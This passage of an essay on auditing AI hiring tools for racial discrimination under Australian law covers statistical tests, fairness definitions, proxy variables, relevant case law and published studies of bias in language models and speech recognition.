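On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies, concluded that the American government's own guidelines relied on an unconstitutional reading of the main employment discrimination statute. In its announcement, the Justice Department argued that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the employment regulator planned to rescind the parts that interpret the statute. It intended to do so in November 2026,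 with effect from January 2027, although other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal then went to the White House for review.

None of this affects the Act, because the four-fifths rule was never part of Australian law. But the department's argument is relevant to any proposal for an Australian threshold. An employer that knows it is safe at a ratio of 0.80 has a reason to pick just enough people from each group to reach that ratio, which could be direct discrimination.

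### Chance and small groups

A gap can also arise by chance. An auditor needs both a statistical test, which indicates whether there is a difference at all, and a measure of how large it is. Žliobaitė (2015) draws this distinction in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*.

The usual test for two selection rates produces a number called a z-score. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the selection rates of the group and of everyone else, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ the overall selection rate. Then

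$$z=\frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. In the hiring example,

$$z=\frac{0.40-0.24}{\sqrt{0.384\times 0.616\times\left(\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{9000}\right)}}\approx 9.9.$$

If race had nothing to do with the outcome, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. A score of 9.9 would almost never occur, so the auditor can rule out chance.

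Now suppose the group has only 40 members, of whom 10 advanced, and the figures for everyone else are the same. The group's selection rate is 25% and the impact ratio is 0.63, almost as bad as before. But the z-score is only about 1.9, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. If 9 had advanced instead of 10, the z-score would have been about 2.3, which is significant. It makes little sense for a finding of discrimination to depend on one applicant.

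A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If $r$ is the impact ratio, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the numbers of successful applicants, an approximate 95% interval is

$$r\times\exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-s_1}{a_1}+\frac{1-s_2}{a_2}}\right).$$

For the group of 1,000, the interval is 0.54 to 0.67, so the disadvantage is large even at the favourable end. For the group of 40, it is 0.37 to 1.07, which includes both a very harsh requirement and a slight advantage. (Both formulas are approximations, and an exact test is safer for a group this small.)

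A deployer's report of "no significant difference" for the small group would be misleading. If the group's true selection rate were 24%, an audit with 40 members would have only about an even chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. This is a serious problem for Aboriginal peoples and recent migrant communities, who may send an employer only a few dozen applications a year.

When groups are very large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If 39.5% of 100,000 group members and 40% of 900,000 others are selected, the z-score is about 3.1, although the impact ratio is 0.99. The difference is probably real, but it's hard to see how it would impair anyone's equal enjoyment of the right to work.

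The Act does not require a complainant to reach the 5% level. Civil courts decide whether something is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities), and they can consider a z-score of 1.9 together with other evidence, such as how the model treats a particular input. The test measures how surprising the figures would be if race and outcome were unrelated, so a z-score of 1.9 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the requirement harmed the group.

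### Combining intakes and jobs

The best remedy for a small sample is more data. If the group of 40 had the same results in three successive intakes, and everyone else did too, the combined z-score would be about 3.3. The auditor can combine intakes if the model, the cut-off and the kind of job stayed the same. Combining several racial groups to get a larger sample is riskier, because one group's good results can hide another's bad ones, and section 9(1A) concerns people of the same race or origin as the complainant.

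Combining different jobs can be very misleading. Suppose an employer uses a model for warehouse and office jobs, with these results:

| Job | Group members who advanced | Others who advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 2,400 of 3,000 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1,200 of 6,000 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 1.25 |

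The group's applicants advance at a lower rate for each job but at a higher rate overall, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where most applicants advanced. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Combining results across jobs can also create a gap. In the original hiring example, suppose that 280 group members and 5,400 others applied for a job with a selection rate of 60%, and everyone else applied for one with a rate of 10%. The employer would again select 240 of 1,000 group members and 3,600 of 9,000 others. The impact ratio would be 0.60 even though both groups were selected at the same rate for each job.

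An auditor can avoid both errors by comparing people within each job and then adding up the shortfalls. If everyone who applied for the same job had had the same chance, about 606 group members would have advanced in the warehouse and 39 in the office. The actual numbers were 480 and 20, so the group missed out on about 146 places.

If an auditor tests many jobs separately, some will show a gap by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The auditor should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, or correct for the number of tests.

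### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Combining data from different jobs concealed racial differences in a real hiring system. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

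Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. To build a model for a position, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the games, then trained the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The models recommended about 58% of applicants for an average position. Bommasani and colleagues treated the rest as rejected because employers, who received about 2,400 applications for each position, were unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

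The researchers counted a position as having an adverse impact on a racial group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and the z-score was at least 1.96. They compared each group with the most successful group for that position, required at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and corrected for the number of tests.

| Racial group | Selection rate, all positions combined | Ratio to the highest rate | Positions tested | Positions with an adverse impact |
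|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

The combined ratios are all well above 0.80, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers found nothing to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found that about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on their group. If these applicants had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have succeeded.

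Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%. The corrected figure is better for describing the whole system, but the number of other positions tested is less relevant to a person who applied for only one.

The result is striking because the games did not openly involve race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release. The result also supports measuring each position separately in an Australian audit. An applicant who complains under section 9(1A) has failed to meet one employer's requirement for one job, and evidence that the vendor's other models worked well for other employers would not answer that complaint.

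The study also found that some people were rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is more than chance would predict if each decision were independent. By contrast, repeated rejections were close to what chance would predict in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. When the researchers ran 939 of the pymetrics applicants through 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but real people don't apply for that many jobs. The selection rate for one position does not measure the cumulative harm of repeated rejection, which could make the effect of each requirement more serious.

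About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions, because many positions had too few applicants with a recorded race to test. Missing answers could also have distorted the selection rates in either direction. About 2% of applicants, roughly 68,000 people, said they lived in Australia. But the form used American racial categories, so the data would be little help to an auditor studying Aboriginal applicants.

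The researchers had no independent measure of who would have been good at the jobs. They could therefore show unequal selection rates, but not whether the models rejected suitable people from one group more often than equally suitable people from another.

### Definitions of fairness that consider suitability

Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of fairness, and most of those discussed below depend on knowing who is suitable. Let $Y=1$ if an applicant is truly suitable for the job and $D=1$ if the applicant advances, and let $S$ be the model's score and $R$ the applicant's racial group. Each definition requires a different quantity to be the same for every group.

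| Definition | Quantity that must be equal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | $P(D=1\mid R=r)$ | The share of applicants who advance |
| Equal true positive rates | $P(D=1\mid Y=1,R=r)$ | The share of suitable applicants who advance |
| Equal false positive rates | $P(D=1\mid Y=0,R=r)$ | The share of unsuitable applicants who advance |
| Equal precision | $P(Y=1\mid D=1,R=r)$ | The share of advancing applicants who are suitable |
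| Calibration | $P(Y=1\mid S=s,R=r)$ at every score $s$ | How likely people with the same score are to be suitable |

Calibration often also means that scores are accurate as probabilities, so that 70% of the people who score 70 are suitable.

Suppose that 300 of the group's 1,000 applicants and 4,500 of the 9,000 others are truly suitable, and that 80% of those who advanced in each group are suitable. Then 192 of the 240 group members who advanced are suitable, as are 2,880 of the 3,600 others who advanced.

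| Measure | Group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 4,500 of 9,000 (50%) |
| Selection rate | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) |
| True positive rate | 192 of 300 (64%) | 2,880 of 4,500 (64%) |
| False positive rate | 48 of 700 (6.9%) | 720 of 4,500 (16%) |
| Precision | 192 of 240 (80%) | 2,880 of 3,600 (80%) |

The model is fair by two standards. A suitable applicant has a 64% chance of advancing whichever group they belong to, and a high score is equally reliable for both groups. But the impact ratio is 0.60, and an unsuitable applicant from outside the group is more than twice as likely to advance as an unsuitable group member.

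### Why the definitions conflict

Better programming would not make all these differences disappear. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in 2017, when she was studying scores that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is suitable, which statisticians call the base rate. Let $TPR$ and $FPR$ be the true and false positive rates, and $PPV$ the precision. In a group of $N$ people, $N \times p \times TPR$ suitable people advance. For each of them, $(1-PPV)/PPV$ unsuitable people advance as well. Dividing the number of unsuitable people who advance by the total number of unsuitable people, $N(1-p)$, gives

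$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times TPR.$$

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two terms are equal. The false positive rates must then differ whenever the base rates do, unless the model makes no false positives or never advances a suitable person. In the example, the formula gives a false positive rate of $0.429\times 0.25\times 0.64$, or 6.9%, for the group and $1\times 0.25\times 0.64$, or 16%, for the others.

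Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about the scores themselves, which does not depend on a cut-off. They considered a model that is calibrated, and that also gives suitable people the same average score in each group and unsuitable people the same average score in each group. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and call those averages $a$ and $b$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

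$$p=pa+(1-p)b.$$

This equation must hold for both groups. If their base rates differ, the only solution is $a=1$ and $b=0$, which means the model predicts perfectly. An imperfect model can therefore meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal.

Equal selection rates also conflict with equal precision here. If 40% of the group advanced, that would be 400 people, but only 300 people in the group are suitable. At most 75% of those who advanced could therefore be suitable, compared with 80% of the others who advanced.

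These results show only that a model cannot meet certain definitions of fairness at the same time when the groups differ. They do not show that fairness is impossible, although they are sometimes read that way, and a deployer still has to explain why it chose one definition over another.

The base rates may also be wrong. An employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have performed, so an auditor can't normally calculate true and false positive rates from its records. Performance data exist only for people who were hired, and a manager who underrates members of a racial group will also underrate them in those data. Suppose that 150 of the rejected group members were suitable but recorded as unsuitable. The group would then have 450 suitable applicants, not 300, and its true positive rate would be 43% instead of 64%. Suitable applicants from the two groups would no longer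 appear to be treated equally. The impact ratio would still be 0.60, because selection rates are calculated without judging who was suitable.

### Which measure fits which element

The fourth element of section 9(1A) is that the requirement impairs a racial group's enjoyment of a right "on an equal footing". Selection rates are the most direct evidence of this because they show how often members of each group got the opportunity. Heerey's test relied on them regardless of the candidates' medical talent.

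A true positive rate is a selection rate for a pool that contains only suitable people. An auditor who uses it to decide whether there is an unequal effect must first accept some standard of suitability, usually the employer's own. Whether that standard is a good one is part of the dispute about reasonableness. If the auditor uses a poor standard to define the pool, the gap could disappear before anyone has questioned the standard.

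Error rates and precision are more useful for judging reasonableness. If only 50% of the group's suitable members advanced, compared with 64% of other suitable people, the complainant could argue that the model was inaccurate in a way that harmed the group. Equal rates would help the deployer. Precision of 90% for the group and 80% for everyone else might suggest that the group faced a tougher standard, since the members who advanced were more often suitable. This evidence is limited because precision is an average over everyone above the cut-off, and two groups can have different averages even if the model is equally accurate about people who score exactly at the cut-off.

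How much a false positive matters depends on what the model is used for. In hiring, it gives an unsuitable person a chance, while in child protection it may lead to a family being investigated when they have done nothing wrong. The gap between the false positive rates of 6.9% and 16% in the hiring example is not strong evidence of anything, because under the formula it follows from the groups' different base rates when their precision and true positive rates are equal.

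There is a serious argument for considering suitability from the start. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, object that computer scientists treat unequal outcomes as the main sign of discrimination. They studied British law, which they consider very similar to Australia's. In their view, the law recognises some real differences between people as legitimate, and an audit should separate these differences from a model's errors in estimating them. One of the definitions they discuss is conditional statistical parity, which requires equal outcomes among people with the same legitimate features:

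$$P(D=1\mid L=l,R=r)=P(D=1\mid L=l),$$

where $L$ stands for those features. Restricting the pool to registered nurses is a simple version of this. They also propose a measure of their own, conditional estimation parity, which takes account of estimation error.

By this reasoning, the employer in the example could say that its applicants are already on an equal footing, because suitable people in both groups have the same chance of being selected. The lower selection rate would reflect a difference in suitability that the model did not create.

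But the structure of section 9(1A) suggests that the auditor should not excuse every relevant difference when measuring the effect. Reasonableness and unequal effect are separate elements, and excusing all those differences when measuring the effect would leave little to consider under reasonableness. Sargeant and Magnusson themselves note that a claimant in Britain need not prove why a rule puts a group at a disadvantage; the employer's justification is considered later.

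This distinction helps an Australian complainant less than a British one, because a British employer has to justify the rule and an Australian employer does not. An Australian auditor therefore needs evidence about suitability as well as the ratio of 0.60, even if the only reliable evidence comes from following up the people who were hired.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell doubted that any one measure could settle the legal question. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), they examined European equality law and found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be to count and what evidence is good enough. They thought this flexibility was deliberate, and that programmers who build a fixed definition into a model would be making a choice that belongs to courts and legislatures. They also argued that statistics may have to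 become the usual evidence, because people often can't see automated discrimination in their own cases.

In later work that Sheard describes, the same three researchers divided definitions of fairness into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" ones. Bias-preserving definitions take existing conditions as the baseline. Requiring equal true positive rates is an example, because it treats the 30% and 50% base rates as given, even if worse schools or past discrimination produced them. Requiring equal selection rates does not take those base rates as given, so it can expose inequality that began before anyone applied. An employer may reasonably ask why it should be responsible for the effects of worse schools, and comparing selection rates is not enough to settle whether it should be.

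Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended that courts start with a standard statistic. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, both overall and among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. In the hiring example, the group makes up 12.3% of those rejected and 6.3% of those who advanced. If the comparison among registered nurses showed no difference, the judge would have to decide whether registration was a legitimate reason for the overall gap.

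## Finding variables that stand in for race

Nursing registration explained the whole gap in one version of the hiring example. Most gaps are harder to explain because a model may use hundreds of inputs that are correlated with race and with one another.

These overlapping inputs are proxies, a word that people use for three different things, and the Act does not treat them alike.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

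Sometimes a person chooses an input as a pretext for excluding a racial group. A recruiter who doesn't want Aboriginal staff might tell the software to reject applicants from postcodes where many Aboriginal people live.

An input can also predict the outcome only because it is correlated with race. Suppose that managers used to hire 20% of applicants from one racial group and 40% of everyone else, wherever they lived. The group supplied 800 of the 1,000 applicants from the north of the city and 200 of the 1,000 from the south. The overall hiring rate was therefore 24% for the north and 36% for the south. A model trained on these records with suburb but not race as an input will learn to score northern applicants lower. It will be using suburb purely as a stand-in for race, because suburb made no difference to anyone's chances within either group.

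Other inputs correlate with race but are also relevant to the outcome in their own right. If members of a racial group are less likely to have a truck licence and the job is driving trucks, the licence is a relevant proxy.

An auditor can start to separate a stand-in from a relevant proxy by checking whether the input still predicts the outcome among people of the same race. If $Z$ is the input, $Y$ the recorded outcome and $R$ the racial group, a pure stand-in satisfies

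$$P(Y=1\mid Z,R)=P(Y=1\mid R).$$

This check is reliable only if the records are. If managers disliked strong accents, accent would predict rejection even within a single racial group, so it would appear relevant to the job even though it only reflected the managers' preferences.

Some inputs are hard to classify. Sheard cites research by the video interviewing company HireVue, which found that "minority candidates" disproportionately gave short answers such as "I don't know". A short answer might show that a candidate lacks knowledge the job needs, or it might reflect how that person talks to strangers or to a camera.

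### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

Using an input as a pretext is direct discrimination under section 9(1), because the input disguises a choice about race. The leading statement comes from *Australian Iron and Steel v Banovic*, where a steelworks laid off its newest recruits first. Justices Deane and Gaudron said that the ground a decision-maker gives may not be the "true basis" of the decision, which may instead be a factor common to everyone harmed, or to a significant proportion of them. Nobody had shown that the steelworks chose its layoff rule as a quicker way to get rid of women, but Justice Dawson added that doing so would have been direct discrimination. Justice Sackville of the Federal Court of Australia quoted Justices Deane and Gaudron's statement in the medical examination case.

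A criterion can also match a protected group so closely that using it is discriminatory even without a hidden purpose. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, got in free. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council's rule did not mention sex. An Australian equivalent might be a model that deducts points from anyone who received ABSTUDY, a federal payment for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander students.

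Very few inputs match a racial group that well. The words "a significant proportion" in *Banovic*, if read literally, could turn almost any case of indirect discrimination into a direct one. Sackville noticed that these statements might conflict with the view that the two kinds are mutually exclusive, and left the problem for a future case.

A 2005 appeal suggests that a loose match between a variable and race is not enough to show discrimination. The case concerned a rule on misbehaviour by office holders of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission, a former government body. The trial judge thought the rule discriminatory because it set a higher standard for officials who were more likely to be Indigenous. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission, the appeal court disagreed because the rule covered both Indigenous and non-Indigenous officials. The case was decided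 under section 10 of the Act, which deals with discriminatory laws, but a deployer could use the same reasoning to defend using postcodes in an AI system.

The best authority for complainants is the Macedonian teachers' case, in which Justice Weinberg read "based on" as "by reference to". In July 1994 the Premier of Victoria, Jeff Kennett, told government departments to call the Macedonian language "Macedonian (Slavonic)". Many Macedonian Victorians found the added word deeply offensive, and linguists gave evidence that it served no purpose. The Commission dismissed their complaint. It accepted that the directive was closely related to ethnic origin but thought its true basis was the government's wish to restore peace between the Greek and Macedonian communities.

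Weinberg, in the Federal Court of Australia, set that decision aside in 1998. He worried that if the cause of an act was all that counted, a respondent could always produce an admirable reason for it. One of his examples was the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The official reason was military necessity, but the order still singled out one ethnic group. He did not decide that Kennett's directive was unlawful, and sent the complaint back to the Commission. Victoria appealed and lost in the Federal Court of Australia's *State of Victoria v Macedonian Teachers Association of Victoria Inc* (1999).

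So a deployer that sorts people by reference to race cannot escape section 9(1) by saying it only wanted to save time. But a postcode does not refer to any ethnic group, unlike the directive, which named one group's language. Weinberg still required a close relationship between race and the act, and did not treat a statistical correlation as enough.

An auditor who finds that an input identifies a racial group almost perfectly should report this separately, because it could support a claim of direct discrimination. Weinberg discussed a 1998 case in which the army had rejected a 37-year-old helicopter pilot because applicants had to be between 19 and 28. The army argued that the job needed fit people and that younger pilots tend to be fitter. Justice Wilcox thought that age could serve as a proxy for fitness only if the correlation was extremely close. He was interpreting an exception for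 the requirements of a job, not section 9(1), and he did not say what level of correlation would be enough.

A combination of inputs might stand in for race more closely than any single input. The families in the class action over child protection tools in New South Wales make this argument, and Justice Owens considered it arguable in 2026.

### Accent, sickle cell trait and the clause the Act lacks

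Most Australian discrimination statutes contain a "characteristics extension". Under the Age Discrimination Act, for instance, it is age discrimination to treat someone badly because of a characteristic that people of their age generally have. Two High Court judges explained in 2003 that such clauses stop people from evading the law by using characteristics as proxies. The Racial Discrimination Act has no general clause of this kind.

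In *Philip v New South Wales* (2011), the complainant relied on his accent in place of his race, colour or origin. Federal Magistrate Lloyd-Jones dismissed the claim because a complainant must link the accent directly to one of those characteristics. Sheard concludes that a video interview system that marks down non-native accents is unlikely to breach the federal Act's rule on direct discrimination, but would probably breach state and territory laws.

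*Trindall v NSW Commissioner of Police*, the case about sickle cell trait, shows the same difficulty with an inherited condition. Federal Magistrate Driver noted that people of various Mediterranean backgrounds have the trait, as well as people of African descent. Trindall's race claim failed, but his disability claim succeeded. *A medical condition does not mean inability to do the required work*, a DARU case study for disability advocates, reports that the court found a police medical officer had directly discriminated against him.

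Driver's other reason, that Trindall's African heritage was not a "conscious factor" for the police, is less secure. An appeal court endorsed Weinberg's broader reading of "based on" three years later, and it would be odd for liability to depend on consciousness when a computer makes the selection. But rejecting this reason would not affect Driver's point about who has the trait, and that point applies to most inputs in a hiring model, since people of every racial group live in, for example, the marked-down postcode.

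English ability is a similar case. In 1998 a prisoner named Nguyen argued that two judicial officers had discriminated against him by not insisting on an interpreter, though neither he nor his lawyers had asked for one. He described his limited English as an inherent characteristic of his race or origin. Most of the High Court thought that finding an act "based on" race here would involve "torturing the language of the statute".

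A complainant who can't prove a pretext or a near-perfect match must therefore rely on the indirect discrimination provision, section 9(1A), which fits these facts much better. Among other elements, it requires that a neutral requirement affect the groups unequally. Sheard doubts that direct discrimination would cover a postcode, a second-tier university or the wording of a CV, even with a characteristics extension, because none of these belongs generally to people of one race.

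### Why trace the proxy if the law doesn't require it

Under section 9(1A), the auditor does not have to identify the proxy. If the requirement is to score at least 70, the auditor can compare selection rates to see who is worse off, whether the cause was a suburb, a school or 40 inputs together. This helps when the vendor keeps the model secret.

Tracing the cause matters when the parties argue about reasonableness. Showing that half the gap came from a stand-in with no connection to the work would help the complainant a great deal. If the gap came from truck licences, the deployer would have the stronger argument. The deployer also needs to know what is wrong with a model to repair it.

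The results may also support a claim of direct discrimination. In *Murray v Forward* (1993), the complainant argued that a low opinion of their literacy could only have come from stereotypes about Aboriginal people. Sir Ronald Wilson accepted that racist assumptions can unconsciously guide people in a bureaucracy, but he wanted some evidence of the system and the attitudes in it, and he had none. An auditor can get better evidence from a model than from a bureaucracy, because they can run the model again with different inputs.

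### Predicting race from the inputs

The auditor can begin by training a second model to predict each applicant's racial group from the inputs the hiring model receives. This requires reliable group labels for at least a sample of applicants. The auditor trains the second model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest, so it can't succeed by memorising applicants.

Accuracy is a bad measure of how well a program predicts group membership. If 10% of applicants belong to the group, a program that always guesses "not a member" is right 90% of the time. A better measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher estimate of membership than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every member gets a higher estimate than every non-member.

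The auditor should then repeat the test using only the hiring model's score. If the inputs together give an AUC of 0.95 but the score gives 0.51, the inputs carry plenty of information about race but the model's ranking contains hardly any of it. In the hiring example, the score would give an AUC of about 0.63 if scores follow a bell curve, which means a random applicant from outside the group would outscore a random member about 63% of the time.

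Testing inputs one at a time can miss a proxy for race. Suppose every member of a racial group either lives in the north and studied overseas or lives in the south and studied in Australia, while everyone else has the opposite combinations. If each combination is equally common, neither suburb nor place of study predicts race on its own, but together they show exactly who belongs to the group. Real data are never this clear-cut, but the auditor should still use a method that can detect combinations of inputs that predict race.

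A high AUC doesn't prove that the hiring model uses the information about race in its inputs. If the sample was small, a low AUC is only weak evidence that the inputs lack this information, because a better second model might have predicted race more accurately.

### Removing or scrambling an input

To find out whether the hiring model relies on suburb, the auditor can shuffle the suburbs among the applicants at random, leave everything else unchanged, and score everyone again. If the gap in selection rates falls from 16 percentage points to 9, the model was using suburb in a way that hurt the group with the lower selection rate.

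Scrambling a variable can create records of people who could not exist, such as a 23-year-old with 20 years' experience, and the model's scores for them may be meaningless. It can also miss a variable's influence when another variable carries the same information. If the model can reach the same result from either suburb or school, scrambling only one of them may change little.

Deleting an input and retraining the model instead shows what the deployer would get if it tried the obvious repair. The result can be disappointing. Suppose a model scores 100 applicants from a racial group and 100 others, with a cut-off of 70. It starts everyone at 60, then adds 10 points for living in the south and 10 for speaking a second language. Everyone went to school in the part of the city where they live.

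| Applicant | Group members | Others | Original score | Suburb deleted | Language deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, one language | 40 | 18 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| North, two languages | 40 | 2 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| South, one language | 10 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| South, two languages | 10 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Under the original model, 60 group members and 82 others pass, an impact ratio of 0.73. After the designers remove suburb as a variable, the retrained model gives the same 10 points to people who went to school in the south, so every score and the impact ratio stay the same.

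Deleting the language input makes the result much worse for the group, because the input was helping its members. Without it, only 20 of them get through, compared with 80 others, and the ratio drops to 0.25. A search for proxies would still flag the input, because half the group speaks a second language, compared with a tenth of the others. An auditor who recommended deleting every input that correlates with race would have made the model's outcomes more unequal while appearing to remove bias.

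### Comparing matched applicants

An auditor can also compare the scores of group members and other applicants who have the same relevant qualifications. The auditor might match nurses on registration, years of experience and specialty. If group members still score 6 points lower on average, those qualifications don't explain the difference.

The auditor can then add suspected proxies to the matching. If the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1 among nurses who also live in the same suburb, then suburb, or something correlated with it, probably accounts for most of the gap.

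The result of a matched comparison depends on which characteristics are treated as relevant. Matching people on past performance ratings would hide the effect of a manager's prejudice on those ratings. Leaving out a qualification that matters would produce a gap that looks like discrimination but isn't. In small groups, many members may have no close match and drop out of the comparison, and they could be the people the model treats most unusually.

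### Changing only a name or a dialect

If the system reads text, the auditor can feed it the same CV twice with different names. An auditor with access to the model can run thousands of these pairs in an afternoon, whereas earlier researchers had to wait for employers to call back.

Suppose that a model advances 400 of 1,000 CVs under English names and 370 of the same CVs under Vietnamese names. The pairs with the same result under both names are no help in deciding whether the names mattered. If 50 CVs advanced only under the English name and 20 only under the Vietnamese one, the test statistic is

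$$z=\frac{50-20}{\sqrt{50+20}}\approx 3.6,$$

which chance would rarely produce. The auditor should use many names for each group, since a single name may also suggest someone's age, class or religion. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each pair needs several runs.

For a dialect test, the two texts must have the same meaning and differ only in grammar, spelling or vocabulary. Even a careful test changes one cue at a time, so it can miss the effect of several cues together. A model might ignore the name Nguyen on a CV with no other sign of ethnicity, yet give a lower score to a real applicant whose CV also lists a Vietnamese degree and a job at a community newspaper.

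Language models pose a further difficulty because they have no fixed list of inputs to delete. They turn a CV into long lists of numbers, and information about race may be spread across them. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict race from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about race, but the model may not be using it. To check, researchers alter the relevant pattern inside the model and see whether its answer changes. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't run either test because the vendor doesn't give customers access to these numbers.

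### What experiments on language models have found

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of sentences in African American English and standard American English, some of them matched in meaning. Without mentioning race, they asked the models what sort of person would say each sentence, what job that person might have, and how a court should treat them.

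The models, which included GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an invented criminal trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. When sentencing for murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training with human feedback had improved these descriptions but had not removed the prejudice about dialect. An auditor who only asked a model to describe a racial group would therefore have missed that prejudice.

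These tasks were artificial, so the results are too weak to prove discrimination in court. Studies of CVs come closer to what a deployer does, but their results conflict.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests.

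In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Black men got lower scores than white men with similar qualifications, while women got higher scores. The researchers estimated that, at a given cut-off, these biases could change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

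Adam Karvonen and a co-author found the reverse pattern for race in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Telling the models not to discriminate seemed to work with simple prompts, but it stopped working when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models reacted to other clues, such as the college a candidate had attended. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

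GPT-4o produced opposite results for Black men, or at least for Black candidates generally, in the two 2025 studies. The most likely explanation is that the results depend heavily on the task and the prompt. An auditor can't assume that a newer model is free of the bias, or that it still disadvantages the same group. Employers have since moved on to later models, so the auditor has to test the deployed version with the deployer's own prompt. A preference for the minority group also matters, because section 9(1) covers a "preference" based on race.

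Dialect bias also occurs outside American English. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired standard German sentences with versions in seven regional dialects. The models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative qualities and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Unlike in the American study, the models showed more bias when told that someone spoke a dialect than when given text written in it. Bavarians are not obviously a racial group under the Act, but the study gives auditors reason not to assume that hidden prejudice always disappears when they ask about it directly.

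Accents can affect the outcome of a video interview system by causing errors in the transcript given to a language model. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial systems on recordings of 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that pronunciation contributed to the errors, not just unfamiliar grammar. An auditor of a video interview system therefore needs to test it with audio, because a test that starts from a perfect transcript would miss these errors.

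None of these experiments used Aboriginal names or Aboriginal English, the varieties of English that many Aboriginal people speak. For names, an auditor could borrow from an Australian study of human employers, *Does Ethnic Discrimination Vary Across Minority Groups?* (2012), by Booth, Leigh and Varganova. They sent more than 4,000 made-up applications for entry-level jobs. An applicant with an Indigenous name had to apply for 35% more jobs to get as many interviews as one with an Anglo-Saxon name, and an applicant with a Chinese name had to apply for 68% more. But many Aboriginal people have British names, so a test of distinctive names would not measure how a model treats them.

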